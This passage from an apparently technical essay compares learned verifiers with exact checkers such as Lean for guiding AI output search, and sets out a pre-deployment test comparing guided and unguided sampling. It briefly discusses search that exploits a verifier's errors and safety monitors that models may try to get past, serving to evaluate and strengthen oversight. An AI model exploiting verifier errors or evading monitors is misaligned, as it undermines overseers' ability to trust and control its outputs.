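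Khalifa and colleagues also describe two weaknesses that matter for steering. The scores cluster near 0 and 1, so they separate good candidates poorly, and once a verifier judges one step incorrect, it becomes more likely to judge later steps incorrect. Untrained reasoning models were even worse judges. Changing a few words of the instructions changed their F1 by up to 3 or 4 points, and many of their checks looped without reaching a verdict. A monitor needs a default for when it returns no verdict, and choosing whether to block or allow in that case is a safety decision.

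### Exact checkers

An exact checker avoids the problem of overrated output. For example, Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program accepts a proof only if every inference follows fixed logical rules. Because its acceptance is not a learned estimate, it is as trustworthy after a million attempts as after one. More sampling can therefore only help, and accuracy equals coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct.

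A learned model can still steer the search for a Lean proof. If it steers badly, the search wastes compute or misses a proof that plain sampling would have found, but the model can't get a false proof accepted, because Lean's proof checker makes the final decision.

Exact checking also has limits. Lean verifies the statement as written in Lean, which may differ from the one the writer meant to prove. Every line of a partial proof can be valid without bringing the proof closer to completion, so exact checking doesn't prevent stalling. Test suites check programs exactly, but only on the cases they contain. In oversight, a computer can exactly enforce a narrow rule, such as a list of permitted network addresses, but no comparable check exists for whether an action is harmful.

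### A test to run before deployment

Where no exact check is available, developers can measure directly whether guidance helps. The test compares guided with unguided output on the system they intend to deploy:

1. Use the actual generator and a sample of the actual tasks, including the long and unusual ones.
2. Run one unguided sample, a majority vote where answers can be compared, and a method that applies the same verifier only to finished outputs.
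3. Give each multi-sample baseline the same total compute as the guided search, with the verifier's work included.
4. Repeat the comparison at several search widths, up to at least the largest one planned.
5. Judge the results with something other than the verifier, such as an answer key, an exact checker or people who can't see its scores.
6. Record the verifier's average score next to the judged quality at every width.

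A verifier can help one generator and not another. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, best-of-8 with Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM beat a majority vote by 1.4 points when the generator also had 7 billion parameters, but lost by 0.3 points when it had 72 billion. The losses with reasoning models also suggest that the benefit depends on the generator. Developers should therefore rerun the test whenever they replace the generator or the verifier.

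Testing at several widths is necessary because a gain at width 2 can become a loss at width 4. The score margins that Dalal and colleagues measure can show where selection is nearly random, but only judging the output can show whether selection does harm. If the verifier's average score keeps rising with width while judged quality levels off or falls, the search is exploiting the verifier's errors. A second learned judge is a weak substitute for an independent one, since models trained on similar data may make the same errors.

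The sample also has to be large enough to detect the difference between the methods. If both methods attempt the same *n* tasks, and one succeeds while the other fails on a share *d* of those tasks, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(*d*/*n*). For *d* = 15%, that is 1.7 percentage points with 500 tasks and 1 point with 1,500. Many published gains and losses are under 3 points, so a pilot with 100 tasks would miss most of them.

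A monitor that only flags or blocks needs a different test, one that measures how many real violations it misses at a tolerable rate of false alarms and how that changes when the monitored system can retry. Ordinary traffic may contain too few violations to measure this, so testers have to stage some, including some by people or models trying to get past the monitor.
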